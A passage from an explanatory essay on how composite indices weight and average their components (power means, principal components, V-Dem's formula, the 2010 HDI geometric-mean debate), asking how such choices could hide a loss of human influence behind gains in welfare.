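Grouping can also tilt the result toward influence. If a builder splits influence into the economy, culture and the state, and gives each part the same weight as income or health, influence receives three fifths of the total. The later score is then 0.54 if all three parts stand at 0.30. A better method is to fix the weight of each block first and then divide it among the block's indicators, so that adding or dropping an indicator does not change the balance between welfare and influence. Even equal block weights still set a rate at which gains in welfare can offset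 losses of influence.

### Nominal weight and actual effect

An indicator with a published weight of one third may not have a third of the effect on the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, so he gives each a weight of one third. The three measures are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two. The squared correlation with the final score is then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others, so the staff who rank highly are mostly those who publish a lot.

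The dean can rescale the measures so that they all have the same variance, but correlations between them may still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither is related to publications, the squared correlation with the overall score is 0.657 for both teaching and administration but 0.227 for publications, because measures that move together reinforce each other in the score.

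To measure this in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect. It is the share of the variation in index scores that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a given variable fixed:

S = V[E(y | x)] / V(y)

Here y is the index score, x is the variable, E(y | x) is the average index score at a given value of x, and V is the variance. If the relationship between x and y is linear, S equals their squared correlation. Where it may be curved, the paper estimates E(y | x) by fitting a smooth curve to the data. Main effects can add up to more than 1 when variables are correlated.

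Suppose the standard deviation across countries is 0.20 for income and for health but only 0.05 for influence, and the three are uncorrelated. With equal weights, influence accounts for 3% of the variance in the index. To give all three the same effect, the builder would have to raise the weight of influence to two thirds and cut the other two to one sixth each.

Correlation can weaken the influence dimension's effect on the index even when all three dimensions vary equally. If income and health correlate at 0.7, and influence correlates at −0.3 with each, equal weights give main effects of about 61% each for income and health and 5% for influence. If the negative correlations reach −0.5, the correlation between influence and the headline score is zero. A country's place in the ranking would then give no linear indication of how much influence its people have, although influence officially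 makes up a third of the index.

The paper finds large gaps of this kind in published indices:

- **The 2009 HDI.** Its four indicators had weights from 11% to 33%, yet all had main effects of roughly 80%. They were so closely correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".
- **The 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking.** The ratio of teachers to students, meant to represent teaching, had a weight of 20%. Its share of the combined main effects was 9%.
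- **The Sustainable Society Index.** Two of its five pillars, "Sustainable use of resources" and "Sustainable World", each had a weight of two sevenths. Their main effects were 67% and 9%, a gap that the paper attributes to negative correlations between the pillars.

The Sustainable Society Index is the closest parallel to an index that combines welfare with influence, because high scores on some of its parts tend to go with low scores on others. The paper also calculates which weights would have given each pillar its intended importance. "Sustainable World" would have needed a weight of 0.41 and "Sustainable use of resources" only 0.16. For the other four indices it tested this way, no set of positive weights would have achieved this.

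Main effects describe differences between countries, not changes within one country. In the worked example, a fall of 0.30 in influence takes 0.10 off a country's simple average, whether or not other countries have similar levels of influence. A low main effect is a fault when the builder tells readers that influence counts as much as health but the ranking hardly reflects influence. It isn't always a fault, because if people had the same influence in every country, it would be odd for influence to decide the ranking.

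Builders should therefore publish main effects beside the nominal weights. They should also repeat the calculation on changes over time, since an influence indicator that barely moves from year to year will have little effect on the trend even if it varies widely between countries. If they equalize the variances, they should use standard deviations from a fixed base year, because recalculating them every year would bring back the yearly rescaling that hides a shared decline.

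### Principal components can reward a loss of influence

Some builders take the weights from the data, hoping to avoid value judgements. They usually use principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most across countries. It gives the largest weights to indicators that move together. According to the OECD handbook, such weights correct for overlapping information and do not measure an indicator's theoretical importance. The handbook also lists a weakness of the method, which is that it reduces the influence of indicators that do not move with the others.

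Principal component analysis can give influence a negative weight when influence moves against welfare. With the correlations used above (0.7 between income and health, and −0.3 between influence and each of them), the first principal component weights income, health and influence in the ratio 3 : 3 : −2. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.50. The score in the worked example then rises from 0.60 to 1.20, above the top of the original scale, and the fall in influence accounts for 0.15 of that rise.

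A negative weight would probably alarm readers, but a common version of the method removes the sign by setting weights from the squared loadings, which are the correlations between the indicators and a component. In the handbook's main worked example, an index of technological achievement, technology exports have a loading of −0.64 on a factor where schooling has 0.88 and access to electricity 0.82. Squaring turns the −0.64 into a positive share of 0.16 in that factor. In the income, health and influence example, squaring the loadings on the first component gives influence a positive weight of about 0.18, which reflects how strongly influence conflicts with welfare. Squaring also raises the headline score from 0.60 to 0.79.

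As long as influence and welfare rise together across countries, principal components will give influence a normal positive weight. If the two later diverge, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and the builder updates the weights, the weight on influence will shrink and eventually turn negative just when the decline in influence matters most. Keeping the old weights avoids this, but the builder then needs a reason for them other than the data.

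Paruolo and colleagues report that few index builders use principal components to set weights, partly because the weights are hard to interpret and explain. The Product Market Regulation Index, for instance, dropped the method for a simpler and more transparent one. Principal component analysis is still useful as a diagnostic, because a negative loading for influence is an early sign that the dimensions conflict and that a single score will hide the conflict.

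### "Benefit of the doubt" can set influence to zero

Another method, "benefit of the doubt" weighting, gives each country the weights that suit it best. It divides the country's weighted score by the highest score that any country in the sample achieves under the same weights, and chooses the weights that make this ratio as high as possible. In the method's basic form, the only restriction is that no weight may be negative.

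The OECD handbook explains that these weights are politically appealing because no government can complain that they are unfair. Any other weights would have given it the same score or a lower one. The reasoning is that a country probably does well at what it considers important, so its results reveal its priorities. That is a generous assumption even for ordinary policy, and it fails where influence is falling, because a government's strong record on health is not evidence that its citizens agreed to give up their say.

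Suppose the sample includes a country that scores 1.00 on every dimension. The best weights for the country in the worked example are then all on income and health, so its score after ten years is 0.90, the same as if the builder had left influence out. The score would stay at 0.90 even if influence fell to zero, but readers of the method would still see influence listed among the dimensions.

When influence falls in every country, scores can rise further. If no country in the sample has influence above 0.30, a country at 0.30 can put all its weight on influence and receive the maximum score of 1.00, because it matches the highest value in the sample. The builder can prevent this by using a fixed external benchmark instead of each year's best country.

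The zero weight needs a separate remedy, such as a minimum weight for influence. With a minimum of 0.25, the later score in the example is 0.75, which still hides the loss. The handbook also describes a stronger restriction, on the share that each dimension contributes to the final score. If influence must supply at least a quarter of the total, its weight has to rise as its score falls. At an influence score of 0.30, the required weight is one half and the headline score is 0.60. If influence fell to 0.10, the weight would have to reach three quarters, and the headline score would drop to 0.30. The builder would have to justify choosing a quarter, and the headline score would still be the same in the tenth year as at the start.

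## Arithmetic, geometric and other means compared

Replacing the simple average with another kind of average can keep a single score while requiring larger gains elsewhere to offset each further loss of human influence. Most of the candidates are power means, a family in which a single number sets how much high scores on some components can offset low scores on others.

### One formula for many averages

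For scores x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the weighted power mean is

M = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

The builder chooses the exponent p. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) describes as the most common method. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A lower exponent gives a lower result unless all the scores are equal, in which case every power mean equals that common score.

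The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries that both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The first scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a geometric mean of 2.14, while the second scores four sixes and has a geometric mean of 6. If the first country raises one of its ones to a two, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while a one-point gain in the second country adds only 4%. Under the arithmetic mean, both would gain a quarter of a point. The handbook concludes that a geometric index gives governments more reason to work on their weakest areas, and that countries with some low scores will prefer an arithmetic one.

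It also calls the geometric mean an "in-between solution", because high values can still offset low ones. The first country would match the second if its value of 21 rose to 1,296.

### The geometric mean still rises in the worked example

Income, health and influence all start at 0.60. Income and health rise to 0.90, and influence falls to 0.30. With equal weights, the headline score starts at 0.60 under every power mean. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the total weight that influence would need for the score to stay at 0.60, if income and health share the rest.

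| Mean | Exponent p | Score after ten years | Break-even weight of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.624 | 0.37 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.30 | Any weight is enough for a fall |

If income and health each grow by half while influence halves, the geometric mean of the three scores rises by 4%, because their product is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125. Switching to the geometric mean would therefore not expose the halving of influence in this case.

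*A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) shows that a power mean is the single value closest to the scores, in the least-squares sense, once both are on a transformed scale. The geometric mean is thus an ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale, and the harmonic mean is one taken on a reciprocal scale. This helps explain why the means give different results. The loss of influence is as large as the gain in income on the plain scale, 1.71 times as large on the logarithmic scale, and three times as large on the reciprocal scale. With two gains and one loss, the headline score falls only if the loss counts for more than twice as much as each gain. With equal weights, that happens when the exponent p is below about −0.28.

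### The price of lost influence at each exponent

The rate of substitution follows from the formula in a few lines. Raising both sides to the power p gives

M^p = w₁x₁^p + … + wₙxₙ^p

Now let influence f fall slightly and health h rise by just enough to keep M constant. The two changes must cancel, so

w_h · h^(p−1) · dh + w_f · f^(p−1) · df = 0

and therefore

health gained per unit of influence lost = (w_f / w_h) × (h / f)^(1−p)

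Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, derive the same expression with one more factor, the slopes of the functions that turn raw data into scores. With goalposts of 40 and 90 years, each additional year of life expectancy adds 0.02 to the health score. The table uses this to show how many years of life expectancy would offset a loss of 0.01 in influence, at equal weights.

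| Mean | Influence 0.60, health 0.60 | Influence 0.30, health 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Geometric | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Harmonic | 0.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Minimum | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

The three ordinary means agree in the first column because the exponent matters only once the scores have drifted apart. An early loss of influence from a balanced position is therefore easily offset under all of them. By the end of the decade, offsetting the next 0.01 loss of influence under a harmonic mean would require life expectancy to rise from 85 to almost 90, the upper goalpost.

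Economists usually express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, which for a power mean is 1/(1 − p). It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric, one half for the harmonic and zero for the minimum. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, a 1% rise in health makes up for a 1% fall in influence.

One can also start from the trade-off rate and solve for the exponent. Suppose a survey finds that, with health at 0.90 and influence at 0.30, people want five units of health for each unit of influence they lose. Setting 3^(1−p) equal to 5 gives an exponent p of about −0.46. An exponent chosen this way at least reflects a trade-off that people were asked about, whereas the popular values of 1, 0 and −1 are mostly chosen for convenience.

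A single exponent, however, applies to every pair of dimensions. A builder who lowers it to protect influence also makes it harder for health to offset income, which nobody may have wanted. Decancq and Lugo suggest nesting. The builder could combine income and health into a welfare score with an arithmetic mean, then combine that score with influence using a harmonic mean. A country with 0.40 for income, 0.80 for health and 0.60 for influence gets 0.55 from a single harmonic mean of all three. With two thirds of the weight on welfare, the nested version gives 0.60, because it restricts only the trade-off between welfare and influence.

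### How far influence can fall unseen

The worst case for each mean is the lowest level that influence can reach before the headline score drops below its starting value. Income and health can offset most when they are at the top of their scales. Setting both to 1 and the headline score to 0.60 gives

(2 + f^p) / 3 = 0.60^p, so f = (3 × 0.60^p − 2)^(1/p)

for any p other than 0. For the geometric mean the condition is f^(1/3) = 0.60, so f = 0.60³ = 0.216. The table adds two other starting points, again with all three dimensions equal at the start.

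| Mean | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.60 | Start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Geometric | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.512 |
| Harmonic | 0.182 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If an index has three equally weighted components that all start at 0.60, and human influence falls while the other two rise to 1, the choice of mean determines how much of the loss is hidden. With the arithmetic mean, the headline score rises to 0.667 even when influence falls to zero. With the geometric mean, influence can fall by 64% before the score drops below 0.60, and with the harmonic mean, by 44%. With the minimum, any loss of influence lowers the score.

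An index can hide a much larger loss when a country starts with low scores. From 0.40, a geometric index could hide the loss of more than four fifths of people's influence, because income and health still have so much room to rise. A builder who tests a formula only on rich countries will therefore underestimate the problem.

These limits depend on the income and health scores not exceeding 1. If the builder fixes the upper goalpost for income but does not cap the score, growth can push it above 1. A geometric index would stay at 0.60 with income at 4.32, health at 1 and influence at 0.05. This could happen in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where AI systems keep raising output while people lose influence over it.

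A negative exponent rules this out. When p is below zero, x^p shrinks towards zero as x grows, so the terms for income and health eventually vanish from the sum and only influence is left:

M < (w_f · f^p)^(1/p) = f × (1/w_f)^(1/|p|)

If influence has a weight of one third, a harmonic index can never exceed three times the influence score, however high income and health rise. The limit falls to 1.73 times the influence score at p = −2 and 1.25 times at p = −5. In the handbook's example, the harmonic mean of the country with three ones would stay below 1.34 however much its 21 grew. The geometric mean (p = 0) has no such limit, so large enough welfare gains can always restore the headline score when p is 0 or higher, but not when p is negative and influence has fallen far enough.

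### Zeros and very low scores

If influence falls to zero, a geometric index also falls to zero, as does any power mean with a negative exponent. Decancq and Lugo call this a potentially crucial problem because the index no longer responds to the other dimensions. Life expectancy could drop from 85 years to 45 in a country whose people have no influence, and the index would still be zero.

Whether a single zero should reduce the whole geometric mean to zero depends on the scale. If zero means that people in a society can change nothing, an index's designer might defend an overall score of zero as a deliberate judgement. If the scale runs from the worst to the best case in the sample, the worst performer gets a zero simply for being last. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, has this problem in its geometric version. Its pipeline replaces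 every zero with 10⁻⁹ before taking logarithms, which has little effect on other organisations' scores.

When a country scores zero on one component, the small positive value substituted for that zero largely determines its geometric mean. For a country with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and zero, the geometric mean is about 0.001 with a floor of 10⁻⁹ and 0.20 with a floor of 0.01, although both floors look like technical details. Index builders who want to avoid choosing a floor can use a power mean with an exponent p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the same country scores 0.40 without a floor, but such an index lets high scores offset low ones more than a geometric mean does.

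### What the choice of scale permits

Power means differ in how sensitive they are to a change of units. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, shows this with Dutch pollution data for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have eased. But phosphorus does about ten times as much damage as the same weight of nitrogen, so an analyst could equally report it as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen equivalent. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have worsened. The geometric mean falls in both cases.

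In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) worked out in general which aggregation rules produce a meaningful index, which they define as one where a legitimate change of scale cannot alter how the index ranks two situations. The table gives their main results, as summarised by Welsch, for indices that respond continuously to every variable and treat the variables as separable.

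| Legitimate changes of scale | Meaningful rule |
|---|---|
| A different unit for each variable, but fixed zeros | Geometric mean |
| One common unit for all variables, with fixed zeros | Any power mean |
| A different zero for each variable, but one common unit | Arithmetic mean |
| A different zero and a different unit for each variable | None |

Masses belong in the first row because kilograms and pounds have the same zero, and temperatures belong in the last row because Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both zero and unit. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on testing search engines, gives an example of two sets of temperatures whose geometric means swap order when the temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

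Rescaling by a typical value can cause the same trouble. In an example from Decancq and Lugo, Ann can expect to live 90 years on an income of $1,000, and Bob 50 years on $2,000. If the analyst divides by medians of 80 years and $2,500 and takes a simple average, Ann is better off. If the rest of society then becomes worse off and the medians fall to 60 years and $1,000, Bob comes out ahead, although neither person's life expectancy or income has changed. A geometric mean puts Bob ahead both times.

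This is an advantage of the geometric mean, but it applies only to the upper goalpost. Moving the upper goalpost multiplies all scores on that indicator by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two geometric means is higher. Moving the lower goalpost can, because it shifts the zero point. In the worked example, life expectancy rises from 70 to 85 years. With a lower goalpost of 40, the health score rises by half. With a lower goalpost of 20, it rises by only 30%, and the geometric mean falls from 0.636 to 0.631. The mean rises if the lower goalpost is above 25 years and falls if it is below. Whether a geometric index shows the loss of influence in this example therefore depends on the lower goalpost, which most readers would not think to check.

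Index builders can avoid this problem by using natural zeros where they exist. Life expectancy has one, and so does the share of planted errors that officials catch and correct. Measured from zero years, the gain in life expectancy is 21%, and the geometric index falls by 3%. An expert's rating of citizens' influence on a five-point scale has no natural zero, so an apparent halving may be an artefact of the numbering. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) cautions that a meaningful comparison of geometric means need not be useful. A comparison may hold under any change of units and still depend on a trade-off between indicators that nobody would defend. Welsch acknowledges this tension, since the geometric mean fixes the elasticity at 1 even where the builder thinks it should be lower.

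### Adding and multiplying in V-Dem's democracy index

Some builders combine two rules. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, does so in its Electoral Democracy Index, which covers an important part of human influence. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the current formula. It has five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information. The score is halfway between their weighted average and their product:

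Score = ½ × (weighted average of the five) + ½ × (product of the five)

In the average, elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of one eighth, because a country can score highly on them by meeting formal criteria. The other three components each have a weight of one quarter.

The two halves represent two ideas of what a concept is. On the first, every defining attribute is necessary, which calls for multiplication, so voting rights count for little if the elections are fraudulent. On the second, attributes can partly stand in for one another. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections but people were free to organise and protest, with Italy under Mussolini, where people lacked those freedoms as well. A pure product would score both countries near zero if suffrage were near zero. The project considers both ideas valid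 and has no strong reason to prefer either, so it weights them equally.

The result is not a mean in the usual sense. A country that scores 0.90 on all five components gets 0.75 rather than 0.90, because the product of the five scores is 0.59. A country with perfect scores except for a zero on clean elections gets 0.375, whereas its geometric mean would be zero.

In the worked example with three equal weights, the mixed formula rises from 0.41 to 0.47 because both the product and the average rise. Influence could fall to 0.11 before the score dropped below its starting value, compared with 0.216 under the geometric mean. Adding the average makes it easier for gains in some components to offset a loss in another. This suits V-Dem's purpose but would be a poor way to stop gains in welfare from offsetting lost influence.

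V-Dem's four broader indices are better suited to that job. Each combines the electoral score P with a further component H, such as the quality of public deliberation:

Score = ¼P^1.585 + ¼H + ½P^1.585 × H

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with electoral democracy (P) at 0.5 and H at 1 scores 0.5. Electoral democracy acts as a partial precondition, because a gain in H adds more to the total when P is higher. If influence replaces P and a combined welfare score replaces H, the score in the worked example falls from 0.39 to 0.33. Even with welfare at 1, influence could fall only to about 0.35 before the score dropped below its starting value. V-Dem does not propose this adaptation, and part of the difference arises because it gives influence a block of its own.

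Coppedge and colleagues report that the official electoral formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure average and a pure product. They attribute this to strong correlations among the components. Most countries are strong or weak on every component, so the formulas give similar results. A hidden loss occurs when welfare and influence diverge, so these correlations are not evidence that the choice of formula hardly matters for an index that combines the two.

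### Scoring AI across a range of exponents

Another proposal, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, October 2025), avoids choosing a single exponent. It responds to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AI systems in ten cognitive domains and take the arithmetic mean. On that measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%, although GPT-5 had a zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati objects that a system with no lasting memory is not more than halfway to general intelligence, however good it is at mathematics.

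Fourati computes the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. As support, he cites GPT-5's score of between 10% and 18% on a hard set of visual puzzles and GPT-4's score of about 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks. This support is thin because it involves two models and two unrelated tests, and there is no reason to treat a percentage of puzzles solved as comparable with a percentage of general intelligence.

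Zeros also cause problems here. GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. With ten equally weighted domains, using 10⁻⁹ instead would cut that figure to about 8%.

Very low scores are almost as troublesome. Fourati also applies the method to four models from 2025, using 17 benchmarks. On his data, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower harmonic mean (11% to 17%). Much of the reversal comes from one mathematics benchmark, on which the two models scored 1.0% and 1.6%. Because a strict mean can turn such a small gap into a change of rank, builders who choose a negative exponent need especially precise data where influence is lowest. The danger is still modest at the end of the worked example. If the score of 0.30 could be off by 0.03 either way, the harmonic mean would lie between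 0.51 and 0.57, which is still below 0.60.

Averaging across exponents replaces the choice of a single exponent with the choice of a range, which is also a value judgement. In the worked example, the average from −1 to 1 is 0.62, so this stricter measure also rises while influence halves. With a range from −2 to 0, the average would be 0.54 and the measure would fall. The full curve is more informative than either average because it shows how far readers would have to let gains offset losses to call the decade an improvement. It falls from 0.70 at p = 1 to 0.54 at p = −1 and crosses the starting value near p = −0.28.

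## What the Human Development Index changed in 2010, and what followed

In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean in the HDI with a geometric mean, so that a high score in one dimension could no longer fully make up for a low score in another. Economists have argued about the change ever since. Their dispute is relevant to whether a geometric mean would protect human influence, because it shows how the mean behaves when some other dimension has the lowest score.

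### The old and new formulas

Both versions score health, education and income between goalposts. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar does less for people as they get richer:

Health = (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

Income = ln(Y / Ymin) / ln(Ymax / Ymin)

Here L is life expectancy and Y is income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two ways of combining the scores:

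Old HDI = (Health + Education + Income) / 3

New HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

UNDP also changed the indicators and goalposts in 2010, so comparing the published 2009 and 2010 scores does not isolate the effect of the new mean.

| | Before 2010 | 2010 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 25 to 85 years | 20 to 83.2 years | 20 to 85 years |
| Education | Literacy and enrolment | Mean and expected years of schooling | Mean and expected years of schooling |
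| Income per person | GDP, $100 to $40,000 | GNI, $163 to $108,211 | GNI, $100 to $75,000 |
| Mean | Arithmetic | Geometric | Geometric |

Gross national income (GNI) is what a country's residents earn, including income from abroad. The 2010 index set its income minimum at $163, the lowest figure in the data, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008.

UNDP wanted to end perfect substitution, in which a one-point gain in income always offsets a one-point loss in health. The economist Meghnad Desai had objected to this in 1991, a year after the index appeared. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), a background paper for UNDP, proposed the geometric mean as the remedy. In a passage Anand quotes, the 2010 report says that the new method captures how well rounded a country's performance is, and that changes in any dimension should not "go unnoticed".

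For most countries the switch makes little difference to the score. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives India's figures for 2025, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current goalposts. India's education score is the average of 13/18 for expected schooling and 7.3/15 for mean schooling.

| India in 2025 | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | 0.808 |
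| Expected and mean schooling | 13 and 7.3 years | 0.604 |
| Income per person | $10,332 | 0.701 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | | **0.704** |
| **Geometric mean** | | **0.699** |

India's published score is 0.700, which matches the geometric mean, allowing for rounding in the components. Its three component scores are fairly close together, so the geometric mean is only 0.005 lower than the arithmetic mean.

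The switch to the geometric mean gave Zimbabwe a much lower score in 2010. Its health score was 0.43 and its education score 0.52, but an income of $176 per person gave it an income score of only 0.01. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.32, but UNDP, using the geometric mean, published 0.14, the lowest score of any country.

### What a year of life is worth

Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's research group, asked how much extra income would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. The answer follows from the new formula. If education stays the same, the index stays the same as long as the product (L − Lmin) × ln(Y / Ymin) does. For small changes in life expectancy and income, this requires

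dL / (L − Lmin) + dY / (Y × ln(Y / Ymin)) = 0

and therefore

income value of one year = Y × ln(Y / Ymin) / (L − Lmin)

As income approaches the minimum, the logarithm approaches zero, so the value of an extra year of life falls much faster than income. For Zimbabwe, where life expectancy was 47 years, the formula gives 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or about $0.50. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, reports $0.51, less than 0.3% of the country's average income. He finds $5.51 for Liberia, or 1.7% of income, and about $9,000 for the richest countries, or roughly a tenth of income.

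Under an arithmetic mean, the index values an extra year of life at Y × ln(Ymax / Ymin) / (Lmax − Lmin), where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and the maximums and minimums are the index's goalposts. With the 2010 goalposts, this is about 10% of income per person in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean multiplies this value by the country's income score and divides it by its health score, so the value falls wherever the income score is below the health score. Ravallion found a lower value in all but eight of 169 countries.

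Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, warns that a poor country's HDI could rise with slight economic growth even while its health system collapsed. In Zimbabwe, an increase in income from $176 to $184 would have offset a fall in life expectancy from 47 to 37 years, leaving the index unchanged. With an arithmetic mean and the same goalposts, income would have had to reach about $490.

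Gains in health could barely raise Zimbabwe's score either. Anand repeats Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked second from the bottom. Zimbabwe's score had to rise by a factor of about 1.7. Because health enters the score as a cube root, life expectancy above the index's minimum had to rise about fivefold, from 27 years to 134.

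Much of this came from one goalpost, the minimum income of $163. That was the lowest income on record, and it put Zimbabwe almost at zero by construction, although UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) call the minimum values "natural zeros". UNDP soon lowered the minimum to $100. If it had used that figure in 2010, Zimbabwe would have scored 0.26 instead of 0.14, and a year of life would have been worth $3.70 instead of $0.51.

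Ravallion's most striking figures therefore no longer describe the index, but a year of life still counts for less in poorer countries. South Sudan had the lowest HDI in 2023, with a life expectancy of 57.6 years and an income of $688. In the index, a year of life there is now worth about $35, or 5% of income, compared with about $910, or 9%, in India.

### How a little income can cancel a large loss of influence

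Suppose an index takes the geometric mean of a country's income, health and influence scores, with equal weights. Income rises from 0.05 to 0.10, influence falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and health does not change. Income has doubled and influence has halved, so the product of the three scores is unchanged, and so is the headline score. A gain of 0.05 in income has offset a loss of 0.30 in influence, whereas an arithmetic mean would have fallen by 0.08.

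On the current HDI goalposts, an income score of 0.05 corresponds to $139 a year and a score of 0.10 to $194. In the index, an extra $55 a year per person would therefore fully offset the loss of half of people's influence. A geometric mean is most sensitive to changes in the lowest dimension, which in this country is income. A builder who chose the formula to protect influence would have reduced the extra income needed to offset its loss.

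No country is that poor today. South Sudan's income score is 0.29, and under the geometric mean its income would have to rise from $688 to about $4,700 to offset a halving of influence. An arithmetic mean would require about $5,000, so the two results are close. The danger is greatest when an index's designers set a component's minimum at the worst observed value, as UNDP did in 2010, because some country then scores close to zero on that component and can offset losses elsewhere with tiny gains in it.

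First combining income and health into a welfare score, as in the previous section, largely removes the problem. If health is 0.60, welfare is the arithmetic mean of income and health, and the headline score is the geometric mean of welfare and influence, the same changes lower the headline score from 0.44 to 0.32.

### UNDP's defence and the dispute over Africa

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new index in a 2011 journal article, and Ravallion replied in the same journal. Ravallion and Rodríguez, who was head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, had already set out the main arguments in an online exchange.

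Rodríguez argues that Ravallion misreads the index as a measure of welfare, when it is an index of capabilities, meaning the conditions in which people can form and pursue a meaningful plan of life. Income expands capabilities a great deal when people lack food and shelter but very little once they are rich, so matching the effect of another year of life takes a huge sum in a rich country. He also defends imperfect substitution with the example of a country that has just gone through an HIV epidemic. Such a country should put more emphasis on health than before, but under perfect substitution it would have no reason to.

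The second argument is a good reason to make a loss count for more as a dimension declines. The first argument explains only part of Ravallion's finding. He calculates that the new index values a year of life over 17,000 times as highly in the richest country as in the poorest, while average income is 460 times as high. The logarithm of income, which the old index already used, would by itself produce a ratio of 460. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean.

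In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion also finds it inconsistent to say that trade-offs are irrelevant to an index of capabilities when UNDP objected to perfect substitution, which is a claim about trade-offs. He accepts that the old formula needed fixing but would have used the economist Satya Chakravarty's index, which raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 and then takes a simple average. This index ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with that exponent.

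With an exponent of one half, Chakravarty's index would register the loss of influence in the very poor country above. In the worked example, though, the corresponding power mean rises from 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the geometric mean. Ravallion's remedy avoids extreme trade-offs at the bottom of the scale by letting gains offset losses more everywhere else, which suits an index of welfare better than one meant to reveal a loss of influence.

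The exchange began when the economist William Easterly and his colleague Laura Freschi argued that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez replied that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI of 0.389 was 62.3% of the world average, and that it would have been 64.1% under the old formula. He considered this difference of 1.8 percentage points too small to matter much. Ravallion changed only the type of mean and found sizeable reductions in HDI for countries with low scores, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

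These findings are compatible because Rodríguez compares a regional average with a world average that the new formula also lowers, whereas Ravallion looks at the scores of individual countries. The regional average can stay almost the same relative to the world average even when Zimbabwe loses more than half its score.

Rodríguez also points out that by UNDP's measure of progress, the world's five best performers over the previous ten years were all African, with Rwanda first. That does not answer the complaint about the level of countries' scores, because a geometric mean responds strongly to improvements from a low base. The same formula can give a country a very low score and then raise that score sharply after a modest gain.

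### Should a year of life count the same everywhere?

Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, mainly for an ethical reason. Under the old formula, an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount to every country's score, but under the new one it adds less where people are poor or have little schooling. With current data, one more year adds about 0.0034 in South Sudan and 0.0044 in India, while an arithmetic mean would add 0.0051 in both. Anand thinks these unequal gains conflict with the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life, on which he and Amartya Sen had based their work on human development.

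He also argues that UNDP's stated reason for the new formula counts against it. If a country's income score is zero, its geometric mean stays at zero even when its health score rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

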